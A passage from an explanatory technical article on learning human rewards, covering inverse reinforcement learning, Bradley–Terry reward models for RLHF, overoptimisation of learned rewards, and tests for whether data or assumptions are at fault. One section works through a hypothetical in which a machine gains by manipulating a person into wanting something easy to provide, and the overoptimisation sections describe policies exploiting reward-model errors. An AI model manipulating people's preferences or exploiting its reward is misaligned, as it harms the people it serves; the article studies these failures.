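In the second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Both tests suited the method because knowledge was neatly divided among the demonstrators. If every demonstrator in the first test had overlooked the same portal, adding more of them would not have revealed it.

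### Whether there is a true reward to find

All these methods assume that the person has a reward function, even if nobody can observe it. Armstrong has also questioned this assumption. He thinks that people have many partial models of the world, each with fairly clear preferences that make sense only in familiar situations, and that a complete reward function doesn't exist until somebody combines these preferences into one.

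He illustrates the difference with a person who tells an AI system that they want money and, when asked, says they are sure. If the system assumes people know their true reward, it will accept this and pursue money at the expense of everything else. If it assumes people have only partial preferences, it will ask about unusual cases, such as having a lot of money but nothing to buy and no friends. The person may then realise that they wanted money for what normally comes with it.

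Some evidence supports his view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Shah and colleagues note that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but some of them would take 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow. These choices could come from a person with a single reward and a biased planner, or from one who wants different things at different times.

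If there is no true reward, the misspecification error defined in the first section is undefined, because it is measured from the true reward. The best reply is that a learner can still be wrong even if no single answer is right. Suppose somebody values the delayed prize at between 3.5 and 4.5 units, depending on how one asks. There may be no fact about whether they prefer the prize to a sure 4.2 units. But every value in the range is above 2.5, so an assistant that takes 2.5 units instead of the prize is making a mistake, and an estimate of 1.88 is wrong by at least 1.62. One can then measure the error as the distance to the nearest acceptable reward, and a learner can keep a set of rewards, as the one by Kim and colleagues does.

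This reply works as long as the person's preferences are stable enough to exclude some rewards. It works less well if the learner can influence those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine might show somebody manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. Such a machine can even have an incentive to do this.

Suppose a machine can score 0.10 out of a maximum of 1 at satisfying a person's preferences if it leaves those preferences alone. It could instead manipulate the person into pursuing something very easy to provide, which would score 1 if the person really wanted it and 0.095 if they didn't. The machine assigns a 1 per cent probability to the theory that whatever the person pursues after manipulation is what they really want. The expected score from manipulation is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.104, which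 is higher than 0.10, so by its own estimate the machine does better if it manipulates the person.

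## The same two errors in reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models collect a different kind of data about what people want. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a neural network, called the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

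The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a word. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, with β fixed at 1. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the network should score A one unit higher than B. If they also choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, the formula predicts they will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, because all three answers are scored on one scale, which puts A two units above C. The formula therefore assumes that every judgement comes from the same reward function, plus random noise with a particular distribution.

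The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N drafts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model.

### How many comparisons are enough

Human labels are too expensive for large experiments on this question, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used it to label the higher-scoring answer as better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on these labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher scores from the large model and reduced the harm from optimising against the smaller models. Using four times as many comparisons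 helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. At the best value of N, the true reward from best-of-N sampling grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, one in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and one in M explained only 57 per cent.

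One would expect growth this slow from picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, so the gain can't be larger than from picking the best of 2M. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by 40 per cent, and then doubling the data would add less than 3 per cent.

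Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their result combines the effects of more data and more varied data. In both studies, the labels came from a single reward function, so the experiments show how error shrinks with more data in the favourable case where there is one true reward to find.

### Quality and variety

Real collections of comparisons are less consistent. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources, many of them labeled by language models. In a test on an early version of this collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully checked set did not improve the trained model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

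Random labelling mistakes probably can't explain this. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are reversed at random. An answer that is really 1 unit better then seems 0.57 units better, and one that is 3 units better seems 1.22 units better. The gaps shrink but the order stays the same, so more data should still help. Mistakes that many labels share, such as a preference for longer answers, don't average out, and they amount to a false assumption about what the labels measure.

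The way people checked the labels made a large difference. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks, and the table shows the gain from one round of checking under three sets of conditions.

| What the human checkers had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, other tools and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

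In a separate comparison, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points. The final model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million checked pairs. It averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula throughout. When they added the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6, which suggests that many of those labels had been backwards.

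More varied data doesn't always help. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from internet forums, with 800,000 pairs from each source. On RewardBench, a widely used test, the model trained on the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained on StackExchange's mathematics board alone scored 83.3, so a narrow but careful source beat two broad ones. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a study of training language models on preferences, found that eliciting more diverse answers often lowered their quality and hurt the results.

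The pairs also need to be hard enough for the reward model to learn from them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) paired bad answers from a stronger language model with good answers from a weaker one, because a reward model could too easily tell the stronger model's good answers from the weaker model's bad ones.

Wang and colleagues then trained on 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that look good but contain errors or miss the point. Larger models also improved on many questions with a definite right answer. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear improvement at any model size. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since their models became more neutral about it as the data grew, while some of the people and AI systems behind the tests favoured longer or richer answers. Collecting more votes from one group can't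 remove the difference between its taste and another group's.

### What a benchmark score measures

A good score on RewardBench is weak evidence that a reward model is useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse language models after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that gains from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better scores on seven newer tests.

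*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, and the new scores correlate well with performance in later use. Some of the drop comes from the format. RewardBench uses pairs of answers, but in most of the new test's 1,865 cases, the model must find one good answer among four (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). A model that judges 90 per cent of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent. Picking one answer from several is also closer to how developers use reward models.

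### Pooling people who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward function, but the comparisons come from many people. Suppose 60 per cent of these people slightly prefer answer A, by 0.2 units, and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B, by 3 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08 units.

If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The pooled model then ranks A above B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 units. It would give the same result even if the minority preferred B by 300 units, because each comparison records only which answer someone chose.

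The order reverses if people choose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes. The majority then picks A only 55 per cent of the time and the minority 5 per cent, so A wins 35 per cent overall and the model ranks B first. With this randomness, how often people pick each option partly reflects how strongly they feel. But if the minority preferred B by 30 units instead of 3, A's share would fall only to 33 per cent. As long as the minority almost always picks B, A ranks first only if the majority picks it more than five times in six.

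Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each answer any score.

Under this rule, the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose everyone picks consistently again, and developers add an answer C. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent. The pooled model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

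Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent, have the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild regularity condition. Without such a condition, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited data. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the students who need it.

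The same problem arises when one person follows different instructions at different times. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others mark the less harmful one. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied, so the instruction is a missing feature. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

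| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model in the last row learns a range of possible scores for each answer and judges the answer by the low end. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, so its low end is poor. This method roughly halved the rate of harmful choices and slightly reduced accuracy on helpfulness.

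Another remedy is to record how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates this from how much annotators agree. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, or matched it with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But agreement is not the same as strength, so in the 60/40 example it would show a mild majority for A but not how much the minority cares.

### What people judge when they compare

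Even the judgements of one person with one reward function may not fit the formula. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs often ask people to compare two short recordings of behaviour, called segments. They usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead prefer the segment closer to optimal behaviour.

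Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so under the usual assumption people choose between them at random. But each step away loses 2 units of reward, one for the step itself and one for the step back, so the second segment falls 4 units short of optimal. Under the new assumption, people choose the first segment σ(4) ≈ 98 per cent of the time.

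Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions, that people choose by total reward and that they choose by closeness to optimal, on 1,812 choices by 50 people. The participants had learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid and knew what each move was worth. The closeness-to-optimal model fit the choices better, with a log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With about 180 or more choices, the rewards learned under either assumption led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer than about 90, the closeness-to-optimal model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, and without them its learned rewards led to worse driving than moving at random.

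*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why a false assumption can be fairly harmless. If people judge behaviour by how close it is to optimal, but the learner assumes they judge it by total reward, it learns a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. This differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. As in the café example, the learned reward could still mislead a machine in an environment with different dynamics.

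This false assumption is dangerous when combined with estimation error. Without that error, the best action in every state has a reward of 0, so no route that returns to its starting point can have a positive total reward. If sampling errors give such a loop a total reward of 0.1, a machine that maximises the learned reward can do better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. A machine can avoid this by taking the action with the highest learned value in each state, without planning ahead.

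For language models, a segment is usually a single answer, and developers train the model to maximise the score of each answer separately. If the scores measured only immediate reward, this training would ignore everything later in the conversation, as if the discount factor were 0. Knox and colleagues point out that the training makes more sense if people judge how good a choice the answer was, since that judgement already includes the answer's consequences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores the reverse approach of getting people to judge the way the formula assumes.

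### Why optimisation enlarges both errors

A reward model can score typical answers accurately and still be bad at identifying the best one. Suppose 999 in 1,000 answers have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining answer has a quality of 0, but the model gives it a score of 2. The average error is only 0.002, and the model ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly. The table shows the results when a developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

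| Number of drafts | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

As the developer samples more drafts, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at 31 drafts and then falls sharply. With 1,000 drafts, the developer picks a worthless answer 63 per cent of the time, because searching for the highest score selects answers the model overrates.

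Either too little data or a wrong assumption in the learning algorithm could produce this flaw. A set of 300 comparisons contains 600 answers, and there is a 55 per cent chance that none of them is worthless in this way. If none is, the model has to extrapolate a score for such answers from other kinds of answer, and more comparisons would help. But if the worthless answers contain convincing claims that people don't realise are false, people will prefer those answers, and more comparisons of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

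Optimisation also makes pooling more harmful. In the 60/40 example with consistent choosers, a language model that gives answers A and B equally often loses 0.54 units on average compared with always giving B. A model that maximises the pooled score always gives A and loses 1.08 units.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. In the earlier example, if the worthless kind made up one answer in 10,000, the model could score it at 20 and still have an average error of 0.002. Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a policy trained on a plain maximum-likelihood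 reward can fail, while a version that is pessimistic about poorly covered answers succeeds if the data cover enough.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gain in true reward followed

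gain = d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early.

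Ordinary noise in the scores would not make true quality fall. If the errors followed a bell curve, were independent of quality and varied as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain from selection would be false, but true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models must also make another kind of error, as in the example above.

How far to optimise therefore depends on the data. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the gain can't exceed

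s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, but the formula still shows how K should grow. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by log 10 = 2.3, which for best-of-N sampling means about ten times as many drafts. In the idealised model, where the scores are the best possible estimates, going further is merely useless. With a real reward model, it can do harm.

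Recent results vary. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports 15 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 30 drafts. In two of them, the scores had almost no relation to quality among the selected drafts, so extra drafts brought almost no improvement. Both used what the paper calls a global reward model, presumably one shared by all users, which would make pooling a likely cause. On five tests of correctness, Liu and colleagues' models kept improving as the number of drafts grew, except for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a science test. Anyone can check the answers to those tests, so differences in people's tastes could not have distorted the scores.

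## How to tell which source is at fault and what to do about it

Gao and colleagues could measure how far true quality fell because they used a large reward model in place of people. A developer working with real people has only their recorded choices to work out whether a learned reward is wrong, and whether the cause is too little data or a false assumption.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

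The usual check is to hold back some of the recorded choices and see how well the learned reward predicts them. The learner in the first section's delayed prize example passes this check even though its discount factor is wrong.

A learning curve, which plots prediction error against the amount of data, doesn't expose the mistake either. Learners that assume discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 both predict waiting as often as they have observed it so far, so their curves are identical. Their log loss on new choices falls from about 0.70 after twenty choices to 0.676 after two thousand, and no model can do better on choices this random. The curve shows only whether more data of the same kind would help, which it would if the curve is still falling but not if it is flat.

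Comparing estimates from two random halves of the data has the same weakness. If the halves disagree, the sample is too small, but with enough data both halves give 1.88.

### Changing the delay

The mistake shows when the person chooses under different conditions. If the prize arrives after one step instead of three, the person waits 86 per cent of the time, but the learner, which had estimated the prize's value at 1.88, predicts 67 per cent. Fitting the one-step choices separately gives an estimate of 3.11. The prize is the same in both cases, so one of the learner's assumptions must be false.

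More data make this contradiction clearer. With twenty choices at each delay, the two estimates are typically 1.3 standard errors apart, which could easily be due to chance. The gap is typically 2.9 standard errors with a hundred choices and 9.2 with a thousand. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs about 93 choices at each delay to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

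Pooling the data from the two delays and fitting a single value can hide the problem. The fitted value is 2.49, and the table shows the resulting predictions.

| Delay | Person waits | Predicted from three-step choices alone | Predicted from both delays pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 59% | 59% | 69% |
| One step | 86% | 67% | 78% |
| Average | 73% | 63% | 73% |

The pooled learner gets the average almost exactly right because its errors at the two delays have opposite signs. The person waits less than predicted for a distant prize and more than predicted for a near one, which suggests that they discount more steeply than the learner assumes.

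The section on learning how people choose showed that a learner that treats the discount factor as unknown can recover both its true value and the prize's from the two delays, but only because it knows β and the value of the immediate option. If it wrongly assumes that β is 2, it fits both delays perfectly with a discount factor of 0.79 and a prize worth 2.40. If it assumes that β is 0.5, it also fits them perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.62 and a prize worth 7.47.

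Choices at a third delay would let the learner infer β too, but some delays are much more informative than others. At two steps, the person waits 72.3 per cent of the time, and a learner that assumes β is 2 predicts 73.2 per cent. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 22,000 choices. At ten steps, the person waits 29 per cent of the time and the same learner predicts 18 per cent, so about a hundred choices are enough. A new environment is a good test if the competing explanations predict different behaviour there.

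If the value of the immediate option is also unknown, the learner can infer only that the prize is worth four times as much as that option, no matter how many delays are tested. It again needs a normalisation to fix the exact values.

### Looking for contradictions in larger problems

People who share a goal but differ in patience can provide the same kind of evidence as different delays. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing behaviour under two different discount factors can reveal the reward up to a constant, if the learner knows both factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, examined what happens if the learner has the wrong discount factors. Sometimes no reward reproduces everyone's behaviour, so the learner can conclude that its assumptions are false.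 In other cases exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, but it may be the wrong one.

Yao and colleagues looked for wrong discount factors that still fitted the experts' behaviour, trying combinations in steps of 0.01 in three small simulated problems. With two experts, every combination in one of the problems fitted the behaviour perfectly with some reward, and about 40 per cent of those rewards led to poor results in new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted in any of the three problems. Each extra expert adds an equation for every action in every state but few new unknowns, so false assumptions are less likely to fit the data.

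This test works only if the experts have the same reward. It also used the experts' exact policies, whereas policies estimated from real recordings never agree perfectly. A practical algorithm therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes theirs accept more combinations than the theory allows.

A learner can also check whether its data can determine the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple matrix calculation for this. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal policy for a new environment, even if they leave the reward ambiguous.

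Other tests check for one particular false assumption. A low inferred β can be a sign that the list of features is incomplete, but people may also seem to choose badly because they knew something that wasn't recorded. A doctor, for example, may have noticed a symptom that nobody entered in the patient's record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. If a small, plausible change is enough, missing information is a reasonable explanation, though not a proven one.

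### Training a new policy on the learned reward

Developers often train a policy and a reward model together, with people comparing samples of the policy's behaviour as it learns. A good final policy doesn't show that the reward model is good, because the policy may have succeeded because of the order in which it learned things. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

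In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new ones. After long training, most of the comparisons showed good running. They suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to do first.

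Another task had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the reward model was trained on little data from it and sometimes gave places there a higher reward than any in the inner room. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the rewards from five neural networks, the false high rewards shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

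McKinney and colleagues generated the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward, so the behavioural model was exactly right. The failures came from poor coverage and the way neural networks fill gaps in the data, and retraining is a good test for both. Retraining wouldn't expose the false discount factor in the delayed prize example, because a new policy trained with a prize value of 1.88 and a discount factor of 0.9 still waits for the prize, which is also the best choice for the person.

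Even when the true reward is known, the result of such a test can depend on the environment. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a user who cares equally about a robot taking a short path and moving smoothly. Two estimates of the user's weights are equally far from the truth, but one overvalues smoothness and the other overvalues a short path. On one route, the estimate that overvalues smoothness leaves the user 0.08 units worse off, and the other leaves the user 0.52 units worse off. On a second route, the losses are 0.17 and 0, respectively.

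Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, neither nearly correct weights nor a good result in training limits how badly a robot can do elsewhere. They also measured the correlation between rewards earned in training and rewards earned in other environments, which averaged 0.44 for a navigation task, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks. They drew the estimated weights at random instead of learning them, so the figures may differ for real learners. They suggest testing in several environments, perhaps chosen to make the robot fail.

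### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

A robot can estimate for itself whether it has seen enough. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw many reward functions, with the more probable ones coming up more often.
2. For each reward function, calculate how much the robot's policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward.
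3. Sort the losses and find the value that 95 per cent of them don't exceed.
4. Move a little further up the list to allow for the limited number of draws. With 1,000 draws, this means taking the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

If the resulting bound is low enough, the robot can stop asking for demonstrations. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids, scaling the rewards so that the absolute values of the weights added up to 1.

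| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The real loss was within Brown and Niekum's bound in 98 per cent of cases. Syed and Schapire's method would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what Brown and Niekum's achieved with one. But the two guarantees are of different kinds, because Brown and Niekum's bound covers only rewards that are likely under the assumed model of behaviour.

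Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. They express the loss as a share of the performance difference between the best policy and a random one, so 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches the random one. The user sets a limit, such as 0.3, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound on the loss falls below that limit.

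They compared this with two simpler rules. In one, the robot stops when new demonstrations no longer change its policy. In the other, it stops when it correctly predicts demonstrations it has held back. In two simulated tasks with a finite number of states, the new rule was almost always right about whether the loss was below the limit, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the rule that held some back. Waiting for the policy to stop changing was much less accurate, because several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information.

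Eleven people then taught a robot through an online interface. With the new rule, the robot needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in a grid task and 25 per cent in a driving task, compared with 45 to 69 per cent with the other rules. People rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What these tests assume

Both versions of the test use a Boltzmann model with a fixed β to calculate which rewards are likely. Brown and Niekum tried the test with a simulated demonstrator who acted at random 20 per cent of the time. The bound was reliable for β above 1 and up to 10, but with a β of 50 it was often lower than the real loss, because the learner treated random actions as deliberate. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not unusual.

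In Trinh and colleagues' simulations, as long as no more than about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough data less than 5 per cent of the time. In their study with people, 14 per cent of the demonstrations in the grid task and 8 per cent in the driving task were suboptimal. The test therefore tolerates ordinary mistakes, though the rate in the grid task was fairly close to the limit. Trinh and colleagues leave estimating β for each demonstrator beforehand to later work.

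Mistakes that are more consistent are harder to tolerate. Suppose an assistant must choose between a sure 2.5 units now and the prize now, and it applies the test to choices at the three-step delay. If it uses the false discount factor of 0.9 and has no prior view of the prize's value, then after about 55 choices it is typically 95 per cent certain that the prize is worth less than 2.5. The bound on its loss from taking the sure amount is then zero, so it concludes that it has enough data.

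The real loss is 1.5 units, which is a loss of 2 on Trinh and colleagues' scale, twice as bad as tossing a coin. A learner with the correct discount factor reaches the same certainty after about 43 choices and rightly takes the prize. The test does not distinguish between these two learners. It can be used to confirm that there is enough data only if the behavioural model is right.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

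If estimates from random halves of the data disagree, or the bound on the loss is still high, the learner needs more demonstrations. If a newly trained policy fails in places that the recordings rarely include, the learner needs more varied demonstrations. The learner can help by choosing what to observe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a small number of well-chosen environments can be enough. Trinh and colleagues' robot needed demonstrations in about 13 per cent fewer states when it asked about the state where its possible loss was highest.

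If estimates from different situations contradict each other, more of the same data will only confirm the contradiction. The developer can instead let the learner infer a previously fixed parameter, or give it several behavioural models to compare. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9 and fits the best prize value under each. After a hundred choices at each of the two delays, the odds are typically about 87 to 1 in favour of 0.7. With any number of choices at the three-step delay alone, the odds would stay even, because both models would fit perfectly.

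Comparing models doesn't help if all of them are false, since the learner will become confident in the least bad one. The learner also can't leave the behavioural model entirely unspecified. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume one or learn one from data.

### Demonstrations from a different environment

Sometimes a developer knows that an assumption is false but can't correct it. A self-driving car may have to learn from demonstrations in another car that steers and brakes differently, without any record of how that car responds. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied how much this costs a learner that uses maximum causal entropy IRL. Compared with demonstrations from the learner's own environment, the extra loss is at most

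γ·R·d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest total difference in transition probabilities for any action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 1, a difference of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.9 units, when the best possible total is 10.

One example shows how the learner can lose reward when its environment differs from the expert's. Each chooses once between a state worth 1 unit per step forever and a state worth −1 per step. The learner always gets the state it chooses, but when the expert chooses the good state, it ends up in the bad one 10 per cent of the time. The expert always chooses the good state, so a tenth of its demonstrations end in the bad one. The learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state, so it chooses the bad state 10 per cent of the time.

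With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the learner lose 1.8 units out of a possible 9. The bound from Viano and colleagues allows a loss of 18 here, the whole difference between the best and the worst result, although they call it tight. The example does confirm that the loss grows in proportion to the mismatch.

The proposed remedy is to train the policy against an imaginary opponent who sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10 per cent of the time, its moves account for all the visits to the bad state. The learner then always chooses the good state, and the loss in the example disappears.

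In simulated grids, the opponent method stayed close to the best possible performance as the mismatch grew, while ordinary IRL got steadily worse. With little or no mismatch, it did slightly worse than ordinary IRL because it guarded against a larger mismatch than existed. The main comparison used the best-performing opponent strength, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. If the opponent is too weak, much of the performance loss remains, and if it is too strong, the policy becomes overcautious. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

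Viano and colleagues' guarantee bounds how much a policy loses in the learner's own environment. It doesn't cover whether the reward behind the policy is accurate or would work in other environments, so it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even slightly wrong dynamics can lead to a very wrong reward.

### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

Developers often can't replace poor demonstrations, especially those from many remote users. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) presents Counter-BC, a method that copies what people probably meant instead of exactly what they did. It treats every action within a certain radius of a recorded action as one the person might have intended. It then trains a policy to choose confidently among these actions, which favours simple policies that act similarly in similar states.

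Suppose somebody steers by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three occasions in the same situation. With a radius of 0.2, only 0.3 is close enough to all three actions, so Counter-BC can treat the other two as slips. Counter-BC generally learned better policies than earlier methods in tests with simulated noise and with demonstrations from 20 people, including an air hockey task with a robot arm. Training took about five times as long as ordinary copying.

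The radius is itself an assumption about how large people's mistakes are. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 on a normalised scale, with higher values for less skilled teachers. They list this choice as a limitation of the method. The method also assumes that all teachers are trying to show the same thing.

Counter-BC can't remove consistent mistakes. If the person always steers by 0.5 when they mean 0.3, the demonstrations are already consistent with one another, so the method doesn't correct them. It also learns a policy rather than a reward, so it doesn't reveal what the person wants.

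### Acting when the cause is unclear

If a machine has to act before anybody knows why its reward might be wrong, it can choose an action that does reasonably well under every reward it still considers plausible. Brown and Niekum give the example of a robot that has seen one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstration shows that red is worse than white, but not how much worse. The most likely reward makes red only slightly worse, so a robot that relies on it crosses some red squares. Brown and Niekum instead changed the policy one square at a time, choosing whichever change most reduced the bound on the loss. The resulting policy went around the red squares.

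Trinh and colleagues also tested a rule that compares the robot with an existing safe policy. The robot signals that it is ready only when it is confident of doing better than that policy by a set percentage. This suits a developer who already has a working policy and mainly wants to avoid replacing it with a worse one.

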